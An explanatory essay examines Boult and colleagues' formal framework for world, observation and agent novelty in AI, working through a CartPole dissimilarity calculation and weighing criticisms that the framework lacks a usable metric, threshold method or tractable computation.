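# Can formal definitions of novelty based on dissimilarity be computed in learned representation spaces?

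## What do the formal definitions of novelty say?

In artificial intelligence, a novelty is a situation that differs, in some way that matters, from everything an agent has met before. An agent is any program that takes in observations and acts on them, such as one that steers a car or labels photographs. Researchers have worked for decades on programs that notice such situations, under names that include novelty detection, anomaly detection and open set recognition, but they do not always mean the same thing by "novel". Most would count a photograph of an animal that was absent from the training data. They would agree less readily about a familiar animal in fog, or about a change in the world that no sensor registers.

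*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) proposes a common set of definitions. It came out of DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, a US defence research programme on AI systems that can act effectively in novel situations. A longer version, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, appeared the same year. Boult and Scheirer (2024) edited a book with the same title as the longer version, whose chapters apply the definitions to areas including image classification, handwriting, text and the game of Monopoly.

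The title uses the plural "theories" because the framework is a template, and each way of filling it in gives a different theory of novelty for the task at hand. Each theory is implicit, meaning that it provides a test for whether a given state is novel but no method for producing novel states, much as the equation of a circle provides a test for whether a point lies on the circle but no method for drawing one. Boult and colleagues prefer this to a generative theory because any fixed list of worlds and transformations is a closed world, which leaves out whatever nobody thought to list.

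### The parts of the framework

Take a supermarket self-checkout that identifies fruit with a camera above the scale and then looks up the price.

The *world state* $w_t$ is a full description of the situation at time $t$, including what the agent cannot sense. Here it covers the variety of the fruit, the colour of its flesh and the condition of the camera. The framework represents it as a list of numbers, which users can restrict to what is relevant to the task.

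The *perceptual operator* $P$ turns the world state into an *observation*, $x_t = P(w_t)$. The observation has at most as many numbers as the world state, and usually far fewer. The operator consists of the sensors and any processing outside the agent. In the checkout example, the operator is the camera and the observation is a photograph.

The agent has an internal *agent state* $s_t$ and a state recognition function $f_t$, which maps the new observation and the previous agent state to a new agent state and an action. For a plain classifier, the action is the label it outputs.

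*Experience*, $E_t$, is the record of all world states up to and including time $t$. This record is separate from the agent's memory, so it stays complete even if the checkout deletes every photograph a second after taking it.

Whoever applies the framework supplies its most important unspecified parts, which are two dissimilarity functions and a threshold for each. A *dissimilarity function* takes two states and returns a non-negative number for how different they are with respect to the task. The function for the world is $D_w$ and the one for observations is $D_o$. Their thresholds, $\delta_w$ and $\delta_o$, set how large a difference must be to count. Boult and colleagues allow the functions to be ordinary distances, statistical or information-theoretic measures, or mixtures of these with a hierarchy of concepts.

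### Three kinds of novelty

A world state $w'$ is a *world novelty* at time $t$ if

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w .$$

A new state is novel if its smallest dissimilarity to any state in the record exceeds the threshold. Suppose a dragon fruit is placed on the scale for the first time, and its dissimilarity is 0.9 to the nearest apple on record, 0.8 to the nearest orange and 0.6 to the nearest beetroot. The minimum, 0.6, exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the dragon fruit is novel. Because the formula uses a minimum and not an average, one earlier dragon fruit among a million apples would be enough to make the next one familiar.

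The conference paper compares the new state with experience up to $t-1$, while the longer version takes the minimum dissimilarity over experience up to $t$. Read literally, the longer version includes the new state in the experience it is compared with. The conference wording is preferable because a state's dissimilarity to itself is normally zero, so under the longer version's wording nothing could be novel.

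*Observation novelty* has the same form:

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_o(w, w') > \delta_o .$$

The function $D_o$ takes world states as inputs but must pass them through the perceptual operator before comparing them, so only differences that reach the observation can count. The two definitions can therefore give different results for the same object. A blood orange with an ordinary orange skin is a world novelty if the shop has never sold one and charges a different price for it, yet its photograph resembles thousands of earlier ones. Conversely, a smear of jam on the camera glass makes the photograph of a familiar apple unlike any before it, although nothing relevant to the price has changed.

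*Agent novelty* is defined without a dissimilarity function or a threshold. The framework sets aside a possibly empty collection $N$ of internal states that represent "this is new". An observation is an agent novelty if the state recognition function maps it to a state in $N$ or cannot map it to any internal state. At the checkout, this corresponds to the message "item not recognised". If the checkout charges the dragon fruit as beetroot, there is no agent novelty, because the input was mapped to a familiar state, even though it was the wrong one.

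The combinations have names of their own:

| Event at the checkout | World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dragon fruit; the screen shows "not recognised" | yes | yes | yes | unanimous |
| First dragon fruit; the checkout charges for beetroot | yes | yes | no | ignored |
| First blood orange; the checkout charges for an orange | yes | no | no | imperceptible and ignored |
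| Familiar apple, jam on the camera; the screen shows "not recognised" | no | yes | yes | faux |

Another quantity, regret, measures how much worse an action turned out than the best available one, and so separates harmful novelties from harmless ones.

Agent novelty, then, describes behaviour that anyone can observe in a running system. The other two definitions are standards for judging that behaviour, and they are only as good as the functions and thresholds someone chooses for them. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) later combined the separate spaces for world, perception and agent into a single general one, made up of states, a dissimilarity measure and a record of observations, but the user still has to choose the measure.

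### Who can apply the definitions

Boult and colleagues state that only an oracle, an evaluator who has both the record of true world states and the world dissimilarity function, can determine that a world state is truly novel. The agent has neither and receives only the output of the perceptual operator. For example, an agent that sees only photographs of two oranges with identical skins cannot tell whether their flesh differs in colour. In practice, an experimenter can act as the oracle by running a simulation whose variables are all recorded or by using a dataset with trustworthy labels.

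An agent usually cannot apply the observation-level definition, even though every observation has passed through it. The authors give two reasons. Agents rarely store all their inputs. The more serious reason is that an agent does not have the true $D_o$. It is either still trying to learn such a function from data or using fixed rules from its programmers that approximate one. The conference paper gives a suitable function for a simulated cart balancing a pole, but none for photographs. The book that Boult and Scheirer edited has a chapter on image classification, and according to its preface, each such chapter defines dissimilarity operators for its own domain. The general definitions still include no function that works in every domain, which leaves them open to the objection that they provide no usable metric.

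### Dissimilarity and distance

The word "metric" has a precise meaning here. A function $d$ is a metric if it meets four conditions for all $x$, $y$ and $z$:

- $d(x,y) \ge 0$ (non-negativity)
- $d(x,y) = 0$ exactly when $x = y$ (identity)
- $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$ (symmetry)
- $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$ (the triangle inequality)

The framework requires only the first of the four metric properties, so it permits metrics as well as functions that violate any of the other three.

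The task gives a reason to drop the identity requirement, under which distinct states must have nonzero dissimilarity. Two Granny Smith apples differ in their bruises and in where they lie on the scale, so they are distinct world states and give distinct photographs, but the checkout should charge the same for both. A function that can return zero for distinct states can disregard such harmless differences, however large they are. Keeping a metric and ignoring distances below a threshold may not be enough. Turning an apple over may alter its photograph more than swapping it for another variety does, and then no threshold on the distance between photographs would separate the two cases.

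For the other two conditions, Boult and colleagues appeal to psychology, chiefly to Tversky (1977), *Features of Similarity*. Of 69 students Tversky asked, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the same 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries switched between the groups. Average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. The effect also appeared in an experiment with block letters flashed on a screen, where people mistook a letter for one that contained it (an F for an E, say) 17.1% of the time and made the opposite mistake 12.4% of the time.

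So the evidence against symmetry is solid, although Tversky added that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. The evidence against the triangle inequality was thinner. It rested on an example: Jamaica is similar to Cuba, Cuba (in 1977) to Russia, and yet Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, pointed out that this was an anecdote and that nobody had worked out what the inequality implies for ratings of similarity. They assumed, following a well-known law in psychology, that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. The triangle inequality then becomes

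$$\mathrm{Sim}(A,C) \ge \mathrm{Sim}(A,B) \times \mathrm{Sim}(B,C).$$

Random ratings would break this rule a quarter of the time. The experimenters picked triplets that looked likely to break it, and 4 of 19 country triplets and 10 of 21 others did so significantly more often than chance. One of these was Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, for which 41% of participants gave ratings that broke the rule. When the team discarded ratings that made a violation impossible, the result for countries as a group was no longer statistically significant, while the result for the other items grew stronger. The experiment shows that violations occur, but not that they are common.

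Whether a machine should copy people in this respect is a separate question. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues, 2013) looked at twenty published results on a standard test of whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same face. The six most accurate results came from methods whose scores violate the metric conditions. The best of these reached 93.3% accuracy, against 85.7% for the best fully metric method. But the top three also used side information, so the gap does not measure the effect of the metric conditions alone, and all of these methods are more than a decade old.

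The formulas take a minimum and compare it with a threshold, and they don't use symmetry or the triangle inequality. The definitions therefore still work without those two conditions, but the order of the arguments then matters, with the past state first and the new state second. A non-metric function doesn't have to be built by hand. Tversky scored the similarity of two objects by the features they share, minus separately weighted amounts for the features that only one of them has, and *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) puts that formula into a form that a neural network can learn from data.

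### Encoders and learned representations

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Comparing two photographs number by number is a poor way to compare what they show, since moving an apple a centimetre to the left changes thousands of values. The usual remedy is an *encoder*, a trained neural network or part of one that turns the input into a much shorter list, often several hundred numbers long. This list is a vector of features, and the space of all vectors that the encoder can produce is its *feature space*, or *learned representation*. The encoder learns the features while training on some other objective, such as predicting labels or matching pictures to captions. Researchers hope that inputs with similar content end up close together in this space.

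An encoder $\varphi$ suggests an obvious way to fill the blank at the observation level. Choose a function $d$ that compares two feature vectors, and set

$$D_o(w, w') = d\big(\varphi(P(w)),\, \varphi(P(w'))\big).$$

Everything on the right-hand side is computable, given the stored observations. It is unclear whether the resulting number tracks differences that matter for the task. The framework makes dissimilarity depend on the task, but an encoder normally assigns each image the same vector regardless of the task.

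*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model that ignores context can differ from human judgment. Given pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, such a model picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. People who see the three next to a picture of a deer pick the canoe, because the other two contain animals. The team trained a small additional network to reweight the features according to the context picture, which improved the prediction of human choices by up to 15% over a model without context. Prediction improved with all three encoders they tried, each trained differently. The feature vectors evidently contained the information needed to group the dog with the cart, but a fixed way of comparing the vectors did not reveal it.

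### How researchers judge novelty scores

Most work on learned representations describes novelty in terms of probability distributions. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different one. These categories only partly match the framework's definitions. The first example of a rare fruit may be dissimilar to everything on record even though it comes from the training distribution. An apple from a new supplier with a different mix of varieties is out-of-distribution, but it may look like any other apple. Boult and colleagues allow for the second case. If the world state includes the frequencies of things, a change in those frequencies can be a world novelty.

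A detection method assigns each input a *novelty score*, where higher means more novel, and researchers test it on inputs already known to be normal or novel. Suppose five normal inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five novel ones score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. A threshold of 5.5 catches four of the five novel inputs, a detection rate of 80%. It also flags the normal input that scored 8, so the *false positive rate*, the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, is 20%. Catching the fifth novel input requires a threshold just below 4, which raises the false positive rate to 40%. Because lowering the threshold can raise both rates, researchers fix the detection rate, commonly at 95%, and report the false positive rate at that threshold.

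The second common measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The example has 25 such pairs. The novel input with score 4 ranks above three of the normal inputs, those with scores 6 and 7 each rank above four, and those with scores 9 and 10 each rank above all five. The novel input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

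In the framework's terms, AUROC evaluates the dissimilarity function but not the threshold $\delta_o$. The false positive rate at a fixed detection rate does involve a threshold, but the tester chooses it using the scores of novel examples, which an agent in the field does not have in advance. Neither measure accounts for how rare novelty is. If one fruit in a thousand at the checkout is of a kind the shop has never sold before, a false positive rate of 20% means about 200 needless calls for an assistant for each such fruit. *Prioritizing the Essential* also reports that researchers still have no consensus on how to evaluate novelty detection in evolving data streams.

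## What did it take to compute the dissimilarity in a simple simulated world?

In their conference paper, Boult and colleagues work out one dissimilarity function in full, for CartPole. This is a standard task in Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated tasks for testing agents. A cart slides along a straight track with a pole hinged on top. At every step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force, and it fails if the pole tips too far or the cart strays too far from the centre.

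A short list of numbers describes this world completely. The fixed ones are gravity (9.8), the mass of the cart (1.0), the pole's length (1.0) and mass per unit length (0.1), the force of a push (10), a sideways force on the cart (normally 0), the time between steps (0.02 seconds) and the start time (0). The list also includes the limits for the cart, 2.4 either side of the centre, and for the pole, 12 degrees either side of vertical. The cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity change as the simulation runs, each starting at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. The angle is in radians in the documentation of Gym's successor, Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*. The perceptual operator passes on only these four changing numbers, so the agent never observes gravity or the strength of its own push.

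### Why not Euclidean distance?

The simplest candidate is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists of numbers. Boult and colleagues reject it, partly because it depends on the choice of units. If the cart's mass increases from 1 kilogram to 2, the world state moves a distance of 1, or 1,000 if the mass is in grams.

Euclidean distance also ignores how much each variable matters. Lengthening the time step from 0.02 to 0.04 seconds doubles how much a push changes the velocities in one step, but moves the world state by only 0.02. Raising gravity from 9.8 to 11.8 has no effect on a pole that is exactly upright, but moves the world state by 2, a hundred times as far.

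The distance also separates states that should count as the same. Two runs of the normal CartPole can start up to 0.2 apart, because the starting values are random. But pushing a cart at rest with its pole upright once with the normal force in one world, and once with 20% more force in another, produces observations only 0.07 apart. A threshold low enough to detect the stronger push would also classify some ordinary starting positions as novel.

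### Comparing what happens next

Boult and colleagues instead compare two worlds by what happens in each of them after the same observation and the same push. Call the familiar world $w$ and the new one $w'$. The calculation goes like this:

1. Let an agent that is optimal for $w$ act in $w'$, and record the four numbers it observes at each step, $x'_t$.
2. Write those four numbers into both world states, leaving gravity, masses and forces as they were. The function $M$ does this overwriting.
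3. In both worlds, apply the push $a^*_t$ that is optimal in $w$.
4. Simulate one step in each world, using the transition function $T$.
5. Subtract one resulting observation from the other and square the difference.
6. Average the result over the steps of the run and over many random starts.

Write $o_t(v)$ for the observation that steps 2 to 4 produce in a world $v$:

$$o_t(v) = P(T(M(v,x'_t),a^*_t)) .$$

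With $\mathbb{E}$ standing for the average, the dissimilarity is

$$D_o(w,w') = \mathbb{E}_{x'_0,\,t}\,\big\| o_t(w) - o_t(w') \big\|^2 .$$

One step is short enough to work by hand. Let the push be 10 in the familiar world and 12 in the new one, and let the cart be at rest with the pole upright. Gym's equations of motion, which the code of OCaml's *package fehu* reproduces, become simple in this position. With a total mass of 1.1, a pole mass of 0.1 and half the pole's length, 0.5, a push of force $F$ to the right gives the accelerations

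$$\ddot\varphi = -\frac{F/1.1}{0.5\,(4/3 - 0.1/1.1)}, \qquad \ddot z = \frac{F}{1.1} - \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{1.1}\,\ddot\varphi ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the pole's angle and $z$ the cart's position. For $F = 10$ they come to −14.63 for the pole and 9.76 for the cart. Over a step of 0.02 seconds the cart reaches a velocity of 0.195 and the pole an angular velocity of −0.293. A push of 12 makes both numbers 20% larger, 0.234 and −0.351. The position and the angle stay at zero in both worlds, because the code updates them with the velocities from before the push. The differences are therefore 0.039 and 0.059, and their squares add up to about 0.005.

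The same equations give the effect of other changes. The table is based on the assumptions that the sideways force adds to the push and that the cart and pole are at rest before the agent pushes to the right.

| Change to the normal world | Euclidean distance between world states | Squared difference after one step, pole upright | Squared difference after one step, pole leaning right by 0.1 radian |
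|---|---|---|---|
| Push force from 10 to 12 | 2 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Sideways force from 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Gravity from 9.8 to 11.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.00004 |
| Time step from 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The new measure ranks the changes by their effect on the motion, which Euclidean distance does not. It also detects a change in gravity, even though gravity is not one of the four observed numbers, because gravity affects how a leaning pole moves next. The row for gravity shows why the calculation averages over a whole run, since a comparison from the upright position alone would miss the change.

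### Properties of the measure

Two states of the same world always have a dissimilarity of zero. They can differ only in the four changing numbers, and step 2 sets those to the same values in both. The simulator is deterministic, so it returns identical results when it starts from identical states and applies identical pushes. Boult and colleagues can therefore call a change in CartPole novel whenever the dissimilarity is above zero, without choosing a threshold. This no longer works when prediction is noisy, as it already was in CartPole3D, a three-dimensional version of the task.

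The measure is asymmetric because the first world determines the pushes and the second determines the states from which the comparison starts. Swapping them gives a different agent on a different run, so the averages may differ. For the push force, the gap is tiny because the squared difference barely depends on which states the agent visits. Even at the 12-degree limit, that difference is only about 4% lower than for an upright pole. For gravity, the states matter more because the score grows with the lean of the pole, and one agent may let the pole lean further than the other.

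The result still depends on the choice of units, because the last stage of the calculation is still a squared Euclidean distance, now between observations. Boult and colleagues say only that proper conditioning would reduce this problem. If the angles in the worked step were in degrees, the result would be about 11.25 instead of 0.005, and the cart's velocity would contribute almost nothing.

Their world-level version has a larger flaw. They define it the same way but without the perceptual operator, so it compares complete world states after the step. Those states still include the push force, which is 10 in one and 12 in the other. Taken literally, the formula gives $2^2$ plus about 0.005, so nearly all of the result comes from the plain distance between parameters, which the method was meant to replace. Leaving the fixed parameters out of the final subtraction would correct this.

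### What the experiments found

Boult and colleagues computed the observation-level measure for changes in the push force and in the sideways force, averaging over 20 random initial states. In both cases, the dissimilarity grew as the true force moved away from the one the agent assumed. Gym's equations predict this because the difference between the two next observations is proportional to the error in the force, so doubling the error quadruples the squared difference.

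The agent was only near-optimal. It simulated one push to the left and one to the right, and chose the one that would bring the pole closer to upright. To compare the two, it gave the pole's angle a weight of 1, the pole's angular velocity a weight of 0.005, and the cart's position and velocity a weight of 0. It kept using the normal world's parameters after the world had changed.

How well the agent balanced the pole was separate from the dissimilarity. Boult and colleagues were surprised that reasonable changes to the push force, gravity or the pole's length did not hurt the agent's performance. The agent failed when its push was too weak to counter gravity, or so strong that a single push threw the pole past its limit. A sideways force did hurt performance, and larger forces hurt it more. Above 10, the sideways force exceeded the agent's own push, and the pole fell whatever the agent did.

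The equations explain the result for the push force. The agent chooses only the direction of each push, and in its simulation, left and right pushes shift the pole's predicted motion by equal amounts in opposite directions. The better direction therefore depends on which way the pole is heading and not on the strength of the push, so an agent that knew the correct strength would have made the same choices. A sideways force breaks this symmetry and can change which direction is better.

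In the table, a push that is stronger by 2 has the same score as a sideways force of 2, and the equations give practically the same score for any two such changes of equal size. If the sideways force is harmful and the stronger push is not, no threshold on the dissimilarity can separate them. One objection to Euclidean distance was that it is insensitive to how variables affect the outcome of the task. Its replacement only partly fixes this, because it accounts for how variables affect the motion but reflects the task only through the choice of pushes.

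Boult and colleagues use regret to measure how a change affects the agent's performance. In CartPole, they compute it from a loss that is 1 if the pole or the cart is past its limit at the next step, and 0 otherwise. A near-optimal agent can ignore a novelty with zero regret. A full assessment of a change in CartPole therefore needs a regret score as well as a measure of how differently the world behaves.

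### The ingredients, and which of them cameras lack

The calculation used five things, and most of them are missing when the observations are photographs or video from a real camera.

- *A simulator that can start from any chosen observation.* The overwriting in step 2 is easy in CartPole because the four observed numbers are themselves entries in the world state. Pixels are not. Someone would first have to work out from the picture where everything is and how fast it is moving, and a single photograph does not show speed. For most scenes that people photograph, no such simulator exists.
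- *Known parameters.* The experimenter knew gravity, the masses and the forces in both worlds. A photograph of a street comes with no such list.
- *An optimal agent, or a reference agent in its place.* Boult and colleagues allow an arbitrary reference agent where an optimal one is out of reach, at the price that the dissimilarity then depends on which agent the oracle picked. This is the easiest ingredient to supply. A robot with a camera can use any fixed controller, and for a program that only labels photographs the question hardly arises, since its labels do not affect what the next photograph shows.
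- *Two named worlds to compare.* The experimenter changed one parameter and knew when. An agent in the field receives a single stream of observations, and nobody tells it where the familiar world ends.
- *Observations that can sensibly be subtracted.* A difference of 0.04 in the cart's velocity has a physical meaning. Differences between pixel values have no such meaning.

An agent can compute the dissimilarity with less than this list suggests. The states in the calculation already come from a run in the new world, so the observation that actually follows each push can replace the second simulation. Boult and colleagues point out that their measure amounts to the prediction error of an agent trained in the first world and tested in the second. To compute it, the agent needs only a model of the familiar world and a way to compare predicted observations with actual ones, not the parameters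 of the new world. Sher, Le and colleagues built a planning agent on this principle. It infers that something is novel when the results of its actions diverge from its model's predictions, then searches for changes to the model that would explain those results. With camera images, a learned predictor would have to replace the simulator, and comparing two images would still require a dissimilarity function.

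Simulators remain useful for testing such methods because an experimenter can feed an agent rendered pictures of the cart, still compute the dissimilarity from the four numbers inside the program, and check the agent's novelty scores against it.

### Other domains

The conference paper refers readers to its longer version for applications in three domains. The chapters of Boult and Scheirer's edited book also test predictions of their theories in experiments, but each chapter uses its own dissimilarity functions, so the CartPole formula cannot be applied to them unchanged.

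Monopoly looks like the easiest place to reuse this dissimilarity computation. In *Multi-agent Game Domain*, Bonjour, Haliem and colleagues (2024) simulate a 40-square board on which one agent learns to win more often against three players that follow fixed policies. A program that holds the full state of the game could in principle restart it from any position. But the players roll dice, so two simulations of the same position and move can end differently, and two states of the same world would no longer have a dissimilarity of zero. The experimenter would have to use the same dice rolls in both simulations or compare the probabilities of outcomes.

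The calculation has gone furthest in CartPole3D, where a cart moves on a plane among bouncing balls. In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) computed 64 dissimilarities, 21 of them prediction errors of the kind used in the two-dimensional case. Their agent received a list of 37 to 73 numbers giving the positions and velocities of the objects and the locations of the walls. It received no images, although the simulator can produce them.

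## Is it fair to say that the framework gives no usable metric?

The dissimilarity functions for CartPole and CartPole3D work on positions and velocities, so they are of no use for video clips. AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025) make this complaint in *SMART-VISION*, a survey of human action recognition, which trains programs to label what people are doing in a video. They consider the framework useful for describing what kind of novelty has occurred. But they write that the framework, like an earlier paper by Prijatelj and colleagues that applied it to video, "offload[s]" the distinction between novel and known to a dissimilarity function. They say this gives practitioners "no concrete suggestion" of what a novel class is, though they add that this is "for good reason".

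The reason is that it is hard to define exactly what is "known". If a program can recognise every animal in a zoo, anything else should be novel, but it is unclear whether "bear" covers the extinct California grizzly, or "tiger" the thylacine, a marsupial also called the Tasmanian tiger. AlShami and colleagues consider it impractical to search the training pictures for these animals. Actions are even harder to define. "Swimming" may mean only the recognised strokes or also include a beginner's flailing, and there is no definite moment at which an exhausted swimmer's flailing becomes drowning.

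Researchers do make different choices about which differences count as novel. According to the survey, Zhai and colleagues trained a network to disregard the background, so that swimming in the sea would count as the same action as swimming in a pool. Another question in the survey is whether a program that has only seen people eat rice with spoons or chopsticks should flag someone who eats it by hand. A function that compares utensils would flag that person and one that ignores utensils would not, and which result is right depends on what the program is for.

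Terrance Boult, the framework's first author, is also an author of the survey, and had already criticised the framework in a 2022 paper on CartPole3D. He and his colleagues wrote there that the original model was neither operational nor precise and that it ignored uncertainty. They objected that it included thresholds without any real discussion of how to estimate them, and that comparing each new state with all training states was computationally impractical. They added that in the real world "we never know the actual novelty".

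The charge that the framework has no usable metric combines four complaints, some fairer than others: the framework doesn't specify a dissimilarity function, it has no rule for setting the threshold, it requires too many comparisons, and its main definition compares world states that nobody has access to.

### Any set of unseen states can be the novel ones

The missing function matters a great deal, because without it the definition excludes almost nothing. Let $U$ be any set of world states that do not appear in the record of experience. Set the threshold to 0.5 and define

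$$D_w(w,w') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if exactly one of } w \text{ and } w' \text{ lies in } U,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every recorded state lies outside $U$. A new state in $U$ has dissimilarity 1 to each recorded state, so the minimum is 1 and the state is novel. A new state outside $U$ has dissimilarity 0 to each recorded state and is not novel, so the novel states are exactly the members of $U$.

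Suppose a shop opens on a Wednesday, and let $U$ contain everything weighed on a Tuesday. By this definition, the shop's first dragon fruit, weighed on the first Monday, is familiar, and an ordinary apple weighed the next morning is novel. These results are absurd, but the definition meets every condition that the framework places on a dissimilarity function.

Requiring a true metric would not help. The function above fails only one of the four metric conditions, the identity condition, because it returns 0 for some distinct states. It becomes a metric if it instead returns 0.1 for two distinct states that are both inside $U$ or both outside. The triangle inequality still holds, because any route from inside $U$ to outside includes a crossing step of length 1, and any route between distinct states has length at least 0.1. The threshold of 0.5 still picks out exactly $U$.

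The one real restriction at the observation level is that the function compares only observations, so two states with the same photograph are always classified the same way. If the blood orange's photograph is identical to one on record, no choice of function can make it an observation novelty. But for any set of photographs that the checkout has not yet taken, some choice of function still makes exactly that set novel.

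With a fixed function, new experience can also make a novel state familiar but cannot make a familiar state novel, and a state becomes familiar only by being close enough to one particular earlier state. If a checkout system's record contains red apples and green pears, a red pear is not familiar just because it shares its colour with the apples and its shape with the pears. It has to be close enough to one of those earlier items on its own. However, Boult and colleagues write their dissimilarity functions with experience as a subscript, which allows the function itself to change as the record grows, and even these restrictions no longer hold if it does.

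None of this contradicts the framework, which allows infinitely many theories of novelty for any task. But the comparison with the equation of a circle shows the framework's weakness. Every shape in the plane has an equation of this kind, so we learn nothing about what a shape looks like from knowing that it has one.

Users of probability theory also have to supply the numbers themselves, and few people consider that a flaw. But its rules constrain how those numbers relate, so anyone who gives rain a probability of 70% must give no rain 30%. The framework's rules rarely link one verdict to another in this way, so the verdicts depend almost entirely on the function.

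### Could a neutral function fill the gap?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, that counting shared properties cannot distinguish any pair of things from any other. His argument undermines a natural default for when no better metric is available, which is to call a state novel if it shares few properties with anything on record. If belonging to a class of things counts as a property, then in a world of three things each pair shares exactly two properties, membership of the class of those two and membership of the class of all three. In a world of $n$ things, each pair shares $2^{n-2}$ properties.

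Satosi Watanabe reached the same result for predicates, which are descriptions that can be true or false of a thing. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson sets out the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*.

If we describe each fruit only by whether it is red and whether it is round, there are four possible complete descriptions. A predicate is defined by which of these four it is true of, so there are $2^4 = 16$ predicates. A red apple and a green apple share the predicate "round". A red apple and a banana share the predicate "red exactly if round", since the apple is both and the banana is neither. Each pair also shares the three weaker predicates that follow from the one given, so each pair shares four in total.

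With $n$ complete descriptions there are $2^n$ predicates. Two things with different descriptions share $2^{n-2}$ of them, and each has another $2^{n-2}$ that the other lacks. The shared proportion is

$$\frac{2^{n-2}}{2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

for every such pair.

Blumson shows that excluding artificial properties such as "red exactly if round" is harder than it looks. If only predicates that are true of something count, the proportion stays at one third. If only the complete descriptions count, it is zero for every pair. Blumson's solution is to weight properties by how natural or important they are. With a weight of 1 for "round" and 0 for "red exactly if round", the apples come out more alike than the apple and the banana, but the weights cannot be derived from the logic.

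Goodman had also considered importance and thought it too changeable to rely on. At an airport, the pilot cares about the weight of the luggage and the passengers care about its owner and destination, so they would sort the same bags differently. Similarly, suppose there are three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid and one of water with red food colouring. The plain water is most like the acid in colour, but to a thirsty person it is more like the red water, because both are safe to drink.

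Time makes the difficulty worse for a definition of novelty. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proves a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds. In a common version of the puzzle, a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. If the next emerald is first examined after the date and is green, it shares its color with the earlier ones but, unlike them, is not grue. Whether it counts as a novelty therefore depends on whether the observer starts with "green" or "grue".

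These arguments rule out a universal function based on logic alone, but they allow one tied to a particular task. Goodman accepted that similarity is definite enough once the context is fixed. The framework defines dissimilarity relative to a task, so it already includes the point Goodman emphasized most, that similarity depends on context.

His further, more awkward objection was that once someone names the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes superfluous, because "similar in being red" just means that both are red. The function in the proof is superfluous in the same way, because computing it requires knowing which states belong to $U$, and anyone who knows that doesn't need a dissimilarity. The prediction-based function for CartPole is different, because it returns a positive number for changed gravity even though nobody has marked changed gravity as novel.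 A dissimilarity function is useful for detection only if someone can compute it without already having the list of novelties.

Common practice in action recognition does not meet that standard and is not meant to. Researchers usually train on some classes in a dataset and use the rest as unknowns. In the framework's terms, the dissimilarity is 0 between clips with the same label and 1 between clips with different labels, and the withheld classes are the novel set, much like $U$. Shu and colleagues, for example, started with 50 known classes from UCF101, a collection of videos of people, and added the remaining ones as unknowns. Wu and colleagues trained on the actions of mice and tested on UCF101, which presumably made the unknowns easy to spot. AlShami and colleagues say that splitting a dataset avoids the need to define what is known beyond the dataset's contents. That is acceptable in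 an experiment, where the labels serve as the oracle, but a system in use, such as a camera in a swimming pool, receives no labels.

The complaint that the framework specifies no function is therefore accurate for video and photographs, but it is only partly fair, because no function could have been right for every task. Boult and colleagues could have described how to construct one for images, as they did for the cart, but the general definitions would still have provided no way to judge whether it was good.

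### Thresholds, cost and missing world states

The complaint about thresholds is stronger. Boult and colleagues wrote in the framework paper only that the threshold depends on what the task and the user require for a match. No single threshold works everywhere, because it depends on the scale of the dissimilarity function, but they could have included a method for estimating it from data. The 2022 paper gives such a method, which uses the most extreme dissimilarities seen in normal runs.

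The estimated threshold differs slightly from the framework's threshold, which is the largest dissimilarity at which two states still count as the same for the task. The estimate is drawn from normal data and marks the point beyond which normal variation becomes rare. It controls how often normal inputs raise an alarm, but it can't establish which differences matter for the task. For example, if all the apples on record came from one orchard, a slightly paler apple from another may exceed the estimated threshold even though it has the same price.

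The objection about computation is the weakest of the four because it concerns only the most literal way of applying the formula. For CartPole3D, the training data covered the first 40 steps of 3,000 trials, or 120,000 states. Comparing each of the 200 steps of one test episode with all of these states would take 24 million comparisons. But the formula defines the correct value without prescribing how to find it, and there are faster ways to find or approximate a minimum than checking every stored example.

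Methods that need fewer computing resources may give different results, though. Boult and colleagues replaced the stored states with statistical models of them, and they acknowledge that such a model may classify something as novel when the observation-level definition does not. For example, if the record contains a million apples and one dragon fruit, a model fitted to the whole record may well still treat the next dragon fruit as an extreme case.

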